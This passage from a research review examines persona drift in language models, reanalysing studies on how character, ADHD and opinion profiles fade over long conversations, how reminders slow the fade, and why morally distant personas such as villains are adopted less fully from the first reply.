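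The sample of eight characters is also small. A correlation across eight points has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Testing seven models only partly makes up for this, because all of them played the same eight characters. If Gaston fades quickly in every model, the cause could be his distance from the assistant, his boastful manner or how often he appears in the training text.

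The test is also limited because all eight characters are elaborate fictional identities, and none is merely warm or formal. The data might show whether a very distant character fades faster than a moderately distant one, but they can't show that profiles close to the default last.

Several descriptions also include a change of character. Lestat's prompt says he develops from a selfish vampire into a more compassionate one, and the prompts for Blair Waldorf and Michael Scott describe personal growth. If Lestat becomes more agreeable by round 100, he may be reverting to the default assistant or acting out the later part of his story. Gaston would be a clearer test, since his description only gets darker.

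### When the assistant itself shifts

A return to the default is easier to picture if the default itself is stable. Lu and colleagues saw it change in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and *ContextEcho* found that most of its 23 models shifted during long coding work. These models had no custom profiles, so the study tests whether the default is stable but can't show where a fading profile goes.

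The researchers copied the history of a recorded coding session at 12 points and asked each copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for a fully assistant-like reply. Each model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. The drift score is the filler score minus the session score, which controls for the length of the history.

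On five questions about coding and the model's own experience, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session. For example, a model might deny having any preference after filler but choose Python after the real session. The models could still identify themselves, since answers to questions like "Who are you?" hardly changed, and answers to simple factual questions did not change.

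Across a larger set of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled pieces of real sessions, and histories from unrelated sessions, changed the replies about as much as the correct history did. So the models seem to have responded to the kind of text they were given, and there was no sign of a character that faded gradually as the work went on.

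The models may simply have been imitating the transcript they were given. All 23 received the same transcript, from a session carried out by a Claude model, and the researchers note that they did not test how each model drifts in its own sessions. A model that reads hundreds of chatty replies under the assistant's name might continue in the same style. A custom profile could then fade towards the style of the text in its history, whether or not that is the default.

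The size of the shift is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5 across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.17, while another judge found −0.12, meaning the real sessions made the replies slightly more assistant-like. The combined estimate from five judges was 0.04. However, the judges agreed on which models drifted more. In a later extension to newer models, the scores ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6 to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

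A drift score near zero doesn't always mean the model kept to a cautious assistant manner. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the session, both near the bottom of the scale. But when asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, it broke the format 17.5 percentage points more often after real sessions than after filler. The check for this did not use a judge.

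The researchers also tried to bring the assistant back by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted answer. Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and the effect was still present about 100 messages later. The reminder comes close to stating the answer that the judge scores highly. But exchanges with the same structure about note headings or unit conversions, which don't mention the model's character, also raised the average, to 1.90 and 2.00.

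Many of these models continued to differ from the default assistant throughout a session with thousands of steps, and a brief change of subject brought one of them partway back. This suggests that long conversations do not always drift towards the default, since the models should then have stayed there or returned unaided.

### When the other speaker is also a model

Conversations between models provide more evidence that drift can end somewhere other than the default. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model and others were two different models. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding to track how the conversation changed.

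Conversations between two copies of the same model began much like those between other pairs but ended in a way typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, so assigned roles were not the cause. Even without a profile, a model talking to itself can settle into a different manner from the one it started with. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, while Nemotron replied intensely and mostly agreed with its partner. In Anthropic's own tests, cited in the study, two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols.

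For pairs of different models, the researchers measured how far each one moved towards its partner:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a is the embedding of the model's last reply to a copy of itself, b is that of the partner's last reply to its own copy, and m is that of the model's last reply to the partner. A pull of 0 means the model ended level with its usual endpoint, and 1 means it ended level with its partner's. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. The models also moved off the line between the two endpoints by 73% to 89% of its length, so their last replies were not simple blends of the two.

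These averages probably overstate the influence. The movement and the line are both measured from a, the model's usual endpoint, so chance differences between runs would produce some positive pull even if the partner had no effect. The same kind of error made character A seem more fragile. The judge's ratings provide separate evidence of influence, since Claude Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they did when talking to their own copies.

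The debates also tested assigned opinions, which are closer to value profiles than fictional characters are. After each turn, the models reported their own stance on a five-point scale. The stances of Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose the statement became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

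A model's default stance may not be at the middle of the scale. With no side assigned, Grok settled on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. Grok's persistence therefore fits the claim that a profile close to the default lasts, though it is a single case. But the researchers measured these default stances in conversations between copies of the same model, while models with an assigned side had a different partner. A better baseline would have the same model, with no side assigned, debate the same opponent.

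### When the default is the destination

The best evidence that fading profiles return to the default comes from conversations that gave the model little else to copy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues fixed the user's messages in advance, so the user never reacted to Gaston's boasting or developed a manner Gaston could pick up. The recipes and travel plans were also the kind of work that post-training prepares an assistant to do. Even under these conditions, the return was partial, and harmless requests in interviews were an exception.

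A blunt profile is therefore likely to fade towards the default over an afternoon of ordinary requests. Where a profile ends up is much less certain when the history contains a lot of another model's writing, or when the other speaker has a strong manner of its own. A model with a contrarian profile that debates another model might end up sounding like its opponent, or adopt a manner that neither had at the start.

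In those settings, if profiles fade towards the other speaker, how fast they fade might depend on their distance from that speaker rather than from the default. An experiment could pair the same profile with two partners, one close to the default assistant and one far from it, and also pair a copy of the model without the profile with each partner. If the profiled model became more like the copy in both conversations, while the copy kept its own manner, it would be returning to the default, whereas moving away from the copy and towards its partner would show that it was echoing the partner.

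## Erosion of one trait set at three strengths

The eight characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distance from the default assistant. A cleaner test keeps one set of traits and changes only its strength. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues came closest to this in January 2026 with their ADHD profiles.

The high and moderate prompts are nearly identical. In one version, the high profile describes someone who "frequently" struggles to maintain attention and "regularly" makes careless mistakes. The moderate profile changes those words to "sometimes" and "occasionally", and the low profile describes someone who generally has no such symptoms. Another version gives the levels as numbers (6, 3 or 1 out of 7 for inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity), and a third rewords the description. The seven models produced about 410 usable conversations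 for each profile and 134 with no profile. These were the 18-turn workday conversations described earlier, which three models rated from 0 to 36 without seeing the profile.

| Profile | Observer rating at turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| None | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1.79 |

Average self-reports changed by 0.4 points at most. The models could still describe their profile accurately at turn 18, so truncation can't explain the falling observer ratings. The instruction was still in context but had less effect on what the models wrote.

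The bottom row comes from a model with no profile, which had to make up a day to describe because the task asked for inner dialogue, dealings with other people and moments of distraction or frustration. The gap therefore measures distance from that made-up narrator, who is not quite the default assistant. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that turned into a calmer office worker and one that stopped pretending to be human would both show few symptoms, but only the second would have fully returned to the assistant.

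The results may also not hold for values, because ADHD is a clinical trait. A model has little reason to resist describing missed deadlines and unfinished projects, as the prompts require, but from the start it might resist a profile that puts personal gain first.

### Points lost and proportion lost

Between turns 6 and 18, the high profile's rating fell by 3.5 points and the moderate profile's by 2.4. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the decline as dependent on intensity, which is true when it is measured in points. They don't report the fraction lost, but it can be calculated from their averages.

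For the high profile, the gap is 17.5 − 1.38 = 16.12 at turn 6 and 14.0 − 1.79 = 12.21 at turn 18, so

fraction lost = 1 − 12.21 / 16.12 = 24.3%

For the moderate profile, the gap falls from 11.82 to 9.01, so

fraction lost = 1 − 9.01 / 11.82 = 23.8%

The stronger profile lost 3.9 points of its gap from the default and the weaker one lost 2.8, about 24% in each case. On this evidence, a profile that starts farther from the default loses more points but fades at about the same proportional rate. The calculation starts at turn 6, when the raters gave their first scores, so it leaves out any earlier loss.

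The low profile should be the best test of whether profiles close to the default last, since it is the closest of the three on observer ratings, although self-reports put it furthest away. Its gap below the default grew from 1.28 to 1.50 points because the default rose, so the fraction lost of −17% doesn't mean that the profile became stronger. The profile's own rating was already 0.10, so close to the floor that it would look steady almost regardless of what the model did.

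The ratings may also understate losses near the top of the scale. The high profile's self-report was about 11 points above the moderate one's, but observers put the two only about 4 points apart. When the same models wrote a single account of a workday, no account with the high profile averaged more than 26 out of 36. If raters avoid the highest scores, a loss near the top may lower the ratings less than an equal loss in the middle, and the high profile could have lost more than 24%.

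### Differences between models

The appendix to the January study lists each model's ratings, so the calculation can be repeated with each model's own default as the baseline.

| Model | High: change in rating | High: fraction lost | Moderate: change in rating | Moderate: fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | −5.5 | 30% | −4.7 | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.8 | 31% | −3.6 | 31% |
| GPT OSS 120B | −4.4 | 29% | −3.2 | 27% |
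| Grok 4.1 | −3.5 | 22% | −2.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3.1 | 21% | −2.3 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 | 22% | −0.7 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.3 | 14% | +0.3 | 7% |

The fraction of the profile lost varied much more by model than by profile strength. GPT 5.1 lost about a third of each profile, while Gemini lost 14% of one and 7% of the other. Most models lost similar fractions of the two profiles, and the average across all seven models was 24% for both. The seven aren't a random sample of models, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between high and moderate would run from about −3.4 to +3.4 percentage points.

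The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's high profile and its unprofiled narrator closed by 22%, mostly because the unprofiled narrator became more scattered as the conversation went on. The narrator's rating rose from 2.07 to 4.48, while the high profile's fell by only 1.6 points. Without that baseline, the small drop in the high profile would make the model look like one of the steadiest in the study.

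The three versions of the prompt widen the range of starting distances from the default assistant. The moderate profile written as numbers started with a gap of 7.7 points, less than half the 16.4 points of the reworded high profile, but it lost a similar share of its gap (22%, compared with 25%). The other four combinations lost between 20% and 28%, with no clear trend by starting gap.

### A half-life for profiles

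If profiles lose the same proportion of their gap at every turn, as the two ADHD profiles seem to, their erosion follows the curve

g(t) = g(0) · e^(−kt)

where g(0) is the gap at the first measurement, t is the number of turns since then, and k is the rate of loss. This is the constant-share pattern from the opening section, with r = e^(−k). For the high profile, the 12 turns between the first and last ratings give

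k = ln(16.12 / 12.21) / 12 = 0.0231

and the half-life, the time it takes the gap to halve, is ln(2) / k, or about 30 turns. For the moderate profile it is 31.

The curve also allows a test of a stronger claim about distance, that the rate k is proportional to the starting gap. The moderate profile's gap was 73% of the high profile's, so under this claim its rate would have been 0.0170 and it would have lost 18% by turn 18. It lost 24%, as the high profile did. The difference between the predicted 18% and the high profile's 24% is also larger than variation between models would easily explain. A weaker effect of distance could still have gone unnoticed, since the two starting gaps are fairly close.

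The half-life is much less certain, because estimating it means extending a curve fitted over 12 turns to more than twice that length. The constant-proportion curve predicts a gap of 14.0 for the high profile at turn 12, and the measured gap was 13.8, so the loss was slightly faster than the curve predicts before that turn and slower afterwards. A curve that levels off at a gap of about 9 points passes through all three measurements, and on that curve the gap never halves. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also leave open whether the decline continues or reaches a plateau.

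The raters may also have made the decline look slower than it was. According to the January paper, they read everything the model had written up to each measurement, so a rating at turn 18 covered the early replies as well as the recent ones. If a rating is roughly the average of the text behind it, the gap in the last six turns alone was

3 × 12.21 − 2 × 13.78 = 9.07

for the high profile, a loss of 44% since the first six turns. The moderate profile's loss also comes to 44%. This correction cuts the half-life to about 15 turns, but the two profiles still fade at the same rate. The raters may not have averaged in this way, of course. They might have counted a symptom as present once it had appeared anywhere, which would hide the decline even more.

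### The same test with students

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, repeated the test in May with five models. Each model played a student telling a friend about the school day over nine exchanges. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the friend and asked open questions. Each time, the raters scored only the latest three exchanges. The model without an ADHD profile was told only that it was a student.

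The high profile's average rating fell by 4.0 points, from 16.0 to 12.0, and the moderate profile's fell by 2.8, from 12.27 to 9.44. The unprofiled student's rating was 2.94 at the start and 2.75 at the end. The high profile's gap above the unprofiled student therefore shrank by 29%, from 13.06 to 9.25, and the moderate profile's gap shrank by 28%, from 9.33 to 6.69.

This is a useful replication because each rating covered only recent text and the two fractions were again almost equal. The half-life is about 12 exchanges. The low profile stayed near zero, and this time its gap shrank by 11% instead of growing. The change was less than a point in both studies, so neither result is much evidence of how well close profiles last.

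The May paper also includes open conversations about a workday, which appear to be the same ones used in the January study. The averages match for the same five model families, and the single-reply results match down to the standard deviations, although the two papers list different versions of some models. The May paper describes the conversations as nine exchanges of two messages each, so a turn in the January study was probably one message from either speaker. A half-life of 30 turns would then be about 15 replies from the profiled model.

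The two papers also give different accounts of what the raters read. According to the May paper, raters scored each three-exchange segment separately in all its conversations, which would make the correction for accumulated text unnecessary. The fractions are equal whichever account is correct.

### When the conversation asks about the trait

In a second set of school conversations, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the friend with nine fixed prompts. The model had to imagine a teacher explaining something for 20 to 30 minutes, then discuss group work and homework, in random order. Two standard follow-ups, such as "What do you mean by that?", came after each situation.

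The high profile's rating fell by 0.1 points, a decline 97% smaller than the 4.0 points in the open conversations. The moderate profile's rating also fell by 0.1. But these are changes in the raw ratings, and don't account for the unprofiled student's rating, which rose from 6.00 to 8.49 as it answered the same questions.

| School conversation | Profile | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Fraction lost |
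|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | High | 13.06 | 9.25 | 29% |
| Open | Moderate | 9.33 | 6.69 | 28% |
| Scripted | High | 12.20 | 9.61 | 21% |
| Scripted | Moderate | 6.80 | 4.21 | 38% |

In the scripted conversations, the gap narrowed because the unprofiled student acquired more symptoms while the profiled models kept theirs. The moderate profile lost the larger share of its gap, 38%. Since the profiled models hardly moved, this was not regression, and it is not evidence that closer profiles fade faster. A scripted version about work gave a cleaner result. The default rose by only 0.7 points there, and the high and moderate gaps shrank by 6% and 9%.

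Unlike the open prompts, the scripted ones also told the model that a friend would ask about its school day and that it should answer "in a way that is consistent with your ADHD symptoms". This instruction could have strengthened the profile by itself, so the structure of the conversation may not account for the whole 97%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the unprofiled student received the instruction too. If so, that might help explain why that student showed so many symptoms.

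### Fewer occasions to show the trait

The scripted results raise a serious objection to the whole calculation, because ratings in an open conversation could fall even if the profile stayed as strong as ever. The friend may start with lessons and homework and end up asking about plans for the evening. A student with severe attention problems may then have no reason to mention them, and the raters can score only what they read. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise this possibility, and the steady self-reports fit it. Agreement between raters also dropped from 0.80 to 0.63 over the open school conversations but only from 0.87 to 0.84 over the scripted ones, as one might expect if the later parts of an open conversation gave raters less evidence of the trait.

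The objection also explains the equal fractions. If the later text contained a quarter fewer occasions to show ADHD traits, every ADHD profile would lose about a quarter of its gap, whatever its strength. So the 24% loss in both profiles might reflect only the subject of the conversation, not how well the instruction persisted. And if most of the fall came from missing occasions, a small real effect of distance would be hard to see.

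Lost occasions probably aren't the full explanation for fading. The characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied faded even though they answered the same test questions each time. That study used other personas, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, provides evidence on ADHD. Its simulated friend had instructions to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework, yet the average rating in conversations without reminders fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54.

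The September study also tested private reminders of the profile, which the model saw but the friend did not. When the reminders followed a fixed schedule, ratings stayed about level across the intervals that contained one, changing by an average of −0.55 points with a short reminder and +0.82 with one that repeated the full profile. Across the intervals without a reminder, ratings fell by an average of 4.77 and 5.19 points, respectively. Those intervals include the steep drop at the start, before any reminder. Assuming that drop was 8 points, about what conversations with no reminders lost at that stage, ratings still fell by an average of 3 to 4 points across the remaining intervals without a reminder.

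The reminded models showed their symptoms, so the other models must have had opportunities to do so that they didn't use. A reminder could also have made a model bring up a lost notebook in a conversation where it didn't belong. Still, because the questions were on topic and the reminders worked, it is unlikely that the profiles were fully intact and only lacked an occasion to appear.

A blunt or formal profile can show in any reply, even one about a recipe, so scoring it takes few specially designed prompts. A profile that rejects benevolence may not show until the user asks about a choice that affects someone else. A study of value erosion would need to present such choices at regular intervals, preferably in separate copies of the conversation so that the questions don't remind the model of its profile.

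### Reminders and repeated profiles

The September study mainly tested ways to stop the fading. It used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, with only the high and moderate profiles. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the profiled model. The same four models scored every block of four messages without seeing the profile.

The researchers compared three kinds of private message. The first was a short reminder to remember the persona in the system prompt. The second, a reinjection, repeated the full profile. The third was a tailored instruction, in which a separate monitor model wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. The monitor received the profile, the last four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its rating in the first block. Each message was present for only one reply and was not kept in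 the conversation history.

The short reminder and the reinjection came either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the rating had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value. The tailored instruction came only when the rating had moved that far. The later rate of decline in the table is measured from the second rating onwards, when the messages could first have an effect.

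| Private message | First rating | Last rating | Share of first rating lost | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 72% | – |
| Short reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 59% | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 60% | 27% |
| Reinjection, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 50% | 35% |
| Reinjection, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 51% | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 29% | 87% |

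All five methods slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Intervening only when the rating drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. It also took more interventions, with the median conversation receiving five short reminders or four repeats of the full profile, compared with three on the schedule. Repeating the full profile worked somewhat better than a short reminder, though the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed the high and moderate profiles separately.

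The tailored instruction did best by a wide margin, but the test favoured it. The monitor model was given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the raters later used to measure success, so it could steer the conversation towards what they would score. Its target was also the first block of the conversation rather than the original request, so if a model started with a weak version of the profile, the monitor would help keep it weak.

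The conversations without reminders are a warning against relying on the 30-turn half-life. Over the 24 messages between the first and last ratings, that half-life predicts a loss of 43%, and these models lost 72% of their initial rating. The comparison is loose, because the September study used newer models, a different scale and another scenario. The decline wasn't steady either. The ratings fell by about 8 points between the first two blocks and then by about 2.4 points per block. (These are averages over many conversations, and sudden changes at different moments can also average out to a smooth decline.)

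The September study had no unprofiled conversations, so it lacks the baseline needed to calculate the fraction lost. With any steady baseline above zero, the fraction lost would be more than 72%. The results by strength are also incomplete, since the paper reports how much each method slowed the decline of the high and moderate profiles but not how fast each profile declined without those methods.

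Every method slowed the decline more for the high profile than for the moderate one. The tailored instruction slowed it by 2.25 points per block for the high profile and 1.89 for the moderate profile, and the scheduled reinjection by 1.06 and 0.59. This could mean that stronger profiles respond better to reminders, or that they had more points to lose. Short reminders had a statistically significant effect only on the high profile. The researchers suggest that a general reminder may be enough to revive a vivid persona but gives too little guidance for a subtle one. However, they did not test whether the effect differed between the two profiles, and a significant result for only one of them doesn't establish that it did.

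## How fully distant profiles take hold in the first reply

The ADHD calculations start from the first rating, which came after several replies. By then, the model may already have failed to fully adopt a distant profile.

This initial shortfall can bias a test of the claim in either direction. A study that compares one late reply with the instruction will count the shortfall as fading. If a study instead counts points lost since the first reply, it may find that a profile that started at half strength hardly fades.

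### Two starting points for the same conversation

In an invented example, a judge scores how strongly each reply expresses the profile, and the default assistant scores 0 throughout.

| | Instructed target | First reply | Turn 40 | Lost since the first reply | Missing from the target at turn 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near profile | 10 | 9 | 7.2 | 20% | 28% |
| Far profile | 40 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 60% |

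Both profiles lose a fifth of what the first reply delivered, but measured from the target, the far one seems to have lost more than twice as much as the near one. The two starting points are related by

missing from the target at turn t = s + (1 − s) · f

where s is the initial shortfall as a share of the target and f is the fraction lost since the first reply. For the far profile, that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it had eroded at half the rate, with f at 0.1, it would still be missing 55% at turn 40, compared with 28% for the near profile. Starting from the target can therefore make the more durable profile look like the more fragile one.

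The first reply is the right starting point for measuring erosion, but a far profile that scored only 2 there would be as hard to measure as a near one. If the model refuses the profile, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Kim and colleagues asked it to be selfish, there is no gap to lose, so the fraction lost is undefined. Excluding refusals leaves only the conversations in which the model was willing to adopt the profile, which could make distant profiles look more durable.

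The first reply may not be the strongest. In the experiment by Liscio and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B kept moving towards power for three or four turns before moving back. A one-line instruction such as "be blunt" has no target score, so its shortfall can't be calculated.

If 60% of the profile is missing at turn 40, what an operator should do about it depends on the cause. Repeating the instruction may restore parts of the profile that faded during the conversation, but it is less likely to produce parts that were missing from the first reply.

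### Personas whose parts conflict

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) was an early test of how well models take up awkward personas. Each persona combined a demographic group with an opinion, using Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The groups came in three pairs: liberal and conservative, Black and white, and male and female. For each pair, the study used 20 relevant opinions on which the two groups differed most.

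A persona that combines a group with an opinion is congruous if the group's members are more likely than other survey respondents to hold that opinion, and incongruous if they are less likely. A liberal who supports higher military spending is incongruous. Such people are common. In one Pew survey, 44.5% of liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

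Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement was more likely to support the assigned opinion or its opposite. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion. On a sample of 1,200 statements, GPT-4 agreed well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Subject | Opinion alone | With a congruous group | With an incongruous group | Difference between the groups |
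|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The average difference was 9.7 points, and it was largest for political personas. Adding a group that fits the opinion barely changed the scores, so the loss comes from the conflict between group and opinion. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored almost perfectly when the conflict involved race or gender, but its score on political personas fell from 100% to 83.5%.

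Congruity here means how well the parts of a persona fit each other, not how far the persona is from the default assistant. For example, a conservative who supports higher military spending is congruous and a liberal who supports it is incongruous, but the opinion is equally far from the model's own in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also made a comparison closer to distance from the default. They put the original survey questions to each model without a persona, then checked whether the model was easier to steer towards the opinion it had chosen. It was in 51.5% of cases, barely above chance. So these models seem to have taken up opinions they rejected about as readily as opinions they shared. However, a multiple-choice answer is a form of self-report, and the ADHD profiles showed how poorly self-reports can match what a model writes. Many Americans also hold these opinions, so they are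 a mild test compared with telling a model to disregard other people's welfare.

The models were Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all now several generations old, so the 9.7-point figure is mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues list their use of single statements as a limitation.

### A more recent test with small models

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 3 8B in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*. Each persona is a real Pew survey respondent, described by a short background such as political leaning and income. The model has to choose the respondent's answer to a multiple-choice question. In about 61% of the data, the respondent's view differs from the most common one in their group.

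The QuirkyMind method leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional components. Training first turns the persona into a compact representation and moves it closer to the respondent's true answers and further from the other options. It then teaches the model to express that representation in words. Overall accuracy was 27–29% with a plain prompt and 38–41% with QuirkyMind.

| Model | Plain prompt, congruous | Plain prompt, incongruous | QuirkyMind, congruous | QuirkyMind, incongruous |
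|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% | 27.8% | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5% | 26.8% | 40.6% | 38.2% |

(Llama's overall figure of 40.7% is doubtful, since it is higher than both of the figures it should average. Most of the mismatch comes from politics, where Llama scored 48.4% overall but only 17.9% and 12.3% on the two kinds of persona.)

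The method improved accuracy for both kinds of persona, but the difference between them grew from at most 1.7 points to between 1.5 and 3.3 points.

The models had probably hardly adopted any of the personas, so the tiny difference from a plain prompt doesn't show that they handled incongruous personas well. The sample questions have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, but all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics. This suggests that they gave the same answers whichever persona they were given. The sample prompt also contains only the respondent's background. That isn't enough to predict that a particular conservative holds an unusual view, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a failure to follow the profile.

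Chu and colleagues present their gains as resistance to drift, but "multi-turn" in their experiment means training on a respondent's successive answers, not a long conversation. Because the experiment used three small models whose plain-prompt scores were close to guessing, it provides little evidence about how today's large models take up a conflicting profile and none about how long they keep it.

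### Heroes, egoists and villains

A villain is a better test of distance because the profile conflicts with the assistant's own values. For *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) selected 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. All the characters are non-assistant roles, so comparing the levels mostly isolates values. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and asked it to continue.

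A rater model listed the inconsistencies with the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 · D − 0.1 · M + 0.15 · T

where D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single severity and T is the number of times the character speaks. For example, a character who speaks four times, with one lapse of severity 3 and another of severity 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

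| Moral level | Average score | Change from the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 | – |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| 3. Egoists, who put their own interests first | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| 4. Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 | −0.09 |

The averages in Yi and colleagues' study fall at every level, which they describe as a steady decline, but almost three quarters of the fall comes between the flawed heroes and the egoists. On average, the models had only slightly more trouble with a character who wants to hurt people than with one who is merely selfish. The large drop between flawed heroes and egoists remained when the prompt used the first person, and when models that can reason before answering did so.

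The step could be an artefact of the labels if egoists are much further from flawed heroes than villains are from egoists. Counting the negative traits at each level of the test set gives a rough check. The counts are 2, 89, 514 and 934. The increase from flawed heroes to egoists (425) is almost the same as the increase from egoists to villains (420), but the first comes with a drop of 0.43 and the second with a drop of 0.09. By this measure, the decline does level off after egoists.

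Not every model followed the averages. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell another 0.33 between egoists and villains, while Qwen3-Max with reasoning played villains slightly better than egoists.

Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest average penalties, while cruelty had a somewhat lower one (3.33). This fits the idea that distance makes a profile harder to adopt, since dishonesty and selfishness are close to the opposite of what developers want from an assistant. Loyalty fits less well, because loyal characters had penalties between 3.42 and 3.74 at every moral level even though loyalty hardly conflicts with being a good assistant.

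Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains, and point out that Claude models played villains worse than their general ability would suggest. But DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Max scored lower than any of the Claude models, so the ranking only weakly supports that explanation.

In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. Its characters lacked cunning, but they weren't polite or helpful either. A character can therefore fall short in the first reply, or erode later, without moving towards the default assistant.

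### The same characters with their morals reversed

Villains may differ from heroes in more than their values, for example in how complicated their scenes are. To account for this, *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared characters with matched profiles and also rewrote the same characters with the opposite morals. The study used 211 characters and five openly available models.

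In interviews scored one reply at a time, immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones on a five-point scale. In 18-turn scenes, the gap was 5.9 to 9.2 points on a different scale, on which the moral groups averaged between 25 and 45. The two scales are not comparable, so the larger number in the longer test is not evidence of erosion.

The researchers then rewrote the profiles for two of the models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2, and repeated the scenes.

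| Change to the profile | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral to immoral, almost the whole profile | −22.2 | −19.9 |
| Moral to immoral, goal only | −12.1 | −14.7 |
| Immoral to moral, almost the whole profile | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| Immoral to moral, goal only | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The score fell by 12 to 15 points when a kind character was given a cruel goal, but rose slightly when a cruel character was given a kind one. Both profiles contain the same sort of conflict, similar to that in the incongruous personas that Liu and colleagues built, so conflict alone does not explain the difference. It also matters whether the goal moves the profile toward or away from the assistant's values. The two results together are therefore better evidence than the drop alone that distance from those values reduces how fully a model adopts a profile.

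The full rewrites probably overstate the effect. Qwen3-235B averaged 15.9 on the heroes turned into villains, compared with 29.7 on characters who were immoral from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the rewriting and may not write very convincing villains.

Jun and colleagues also found that as more of the characters in a scene became immoral, the portrayal of goals and morality declined most, while personality traits such as extraversion held up fairly well. A model can apparently reproduce a villain's manner without his aims. Personality questionnaires could therefore miss much of the shortfall in a value profile.

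Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies people prefer, seems to contribute to the shortfall in fidelity to immoral characters. Jun and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B and found that the gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 points before this training to 7.6 after it. Fidelity to the profile rose slightly for moral characters but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. In the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, models with preference training took up assigned opinions more readily than models without it. Both results can be right, since preference training may make a model better at following instructions in general but less willing to be malicious. Some of the shortfall can be recovered, since contrastive decoding more than doubled Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters.

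### From the first reply to the fortieth

If the assistant's values weaken a distant profile in the first reply and keep weakening it in later ones, distant profiles should have both a larger initial shortfall and faster erosion. But the weakening could also happen entirely in the first reply. A model told to be a ruthless egoist might start out as a milder egoist and then maintain that character as well as it would any other. In the notation of the earlier example, s would rise with distance while f stayed the same.

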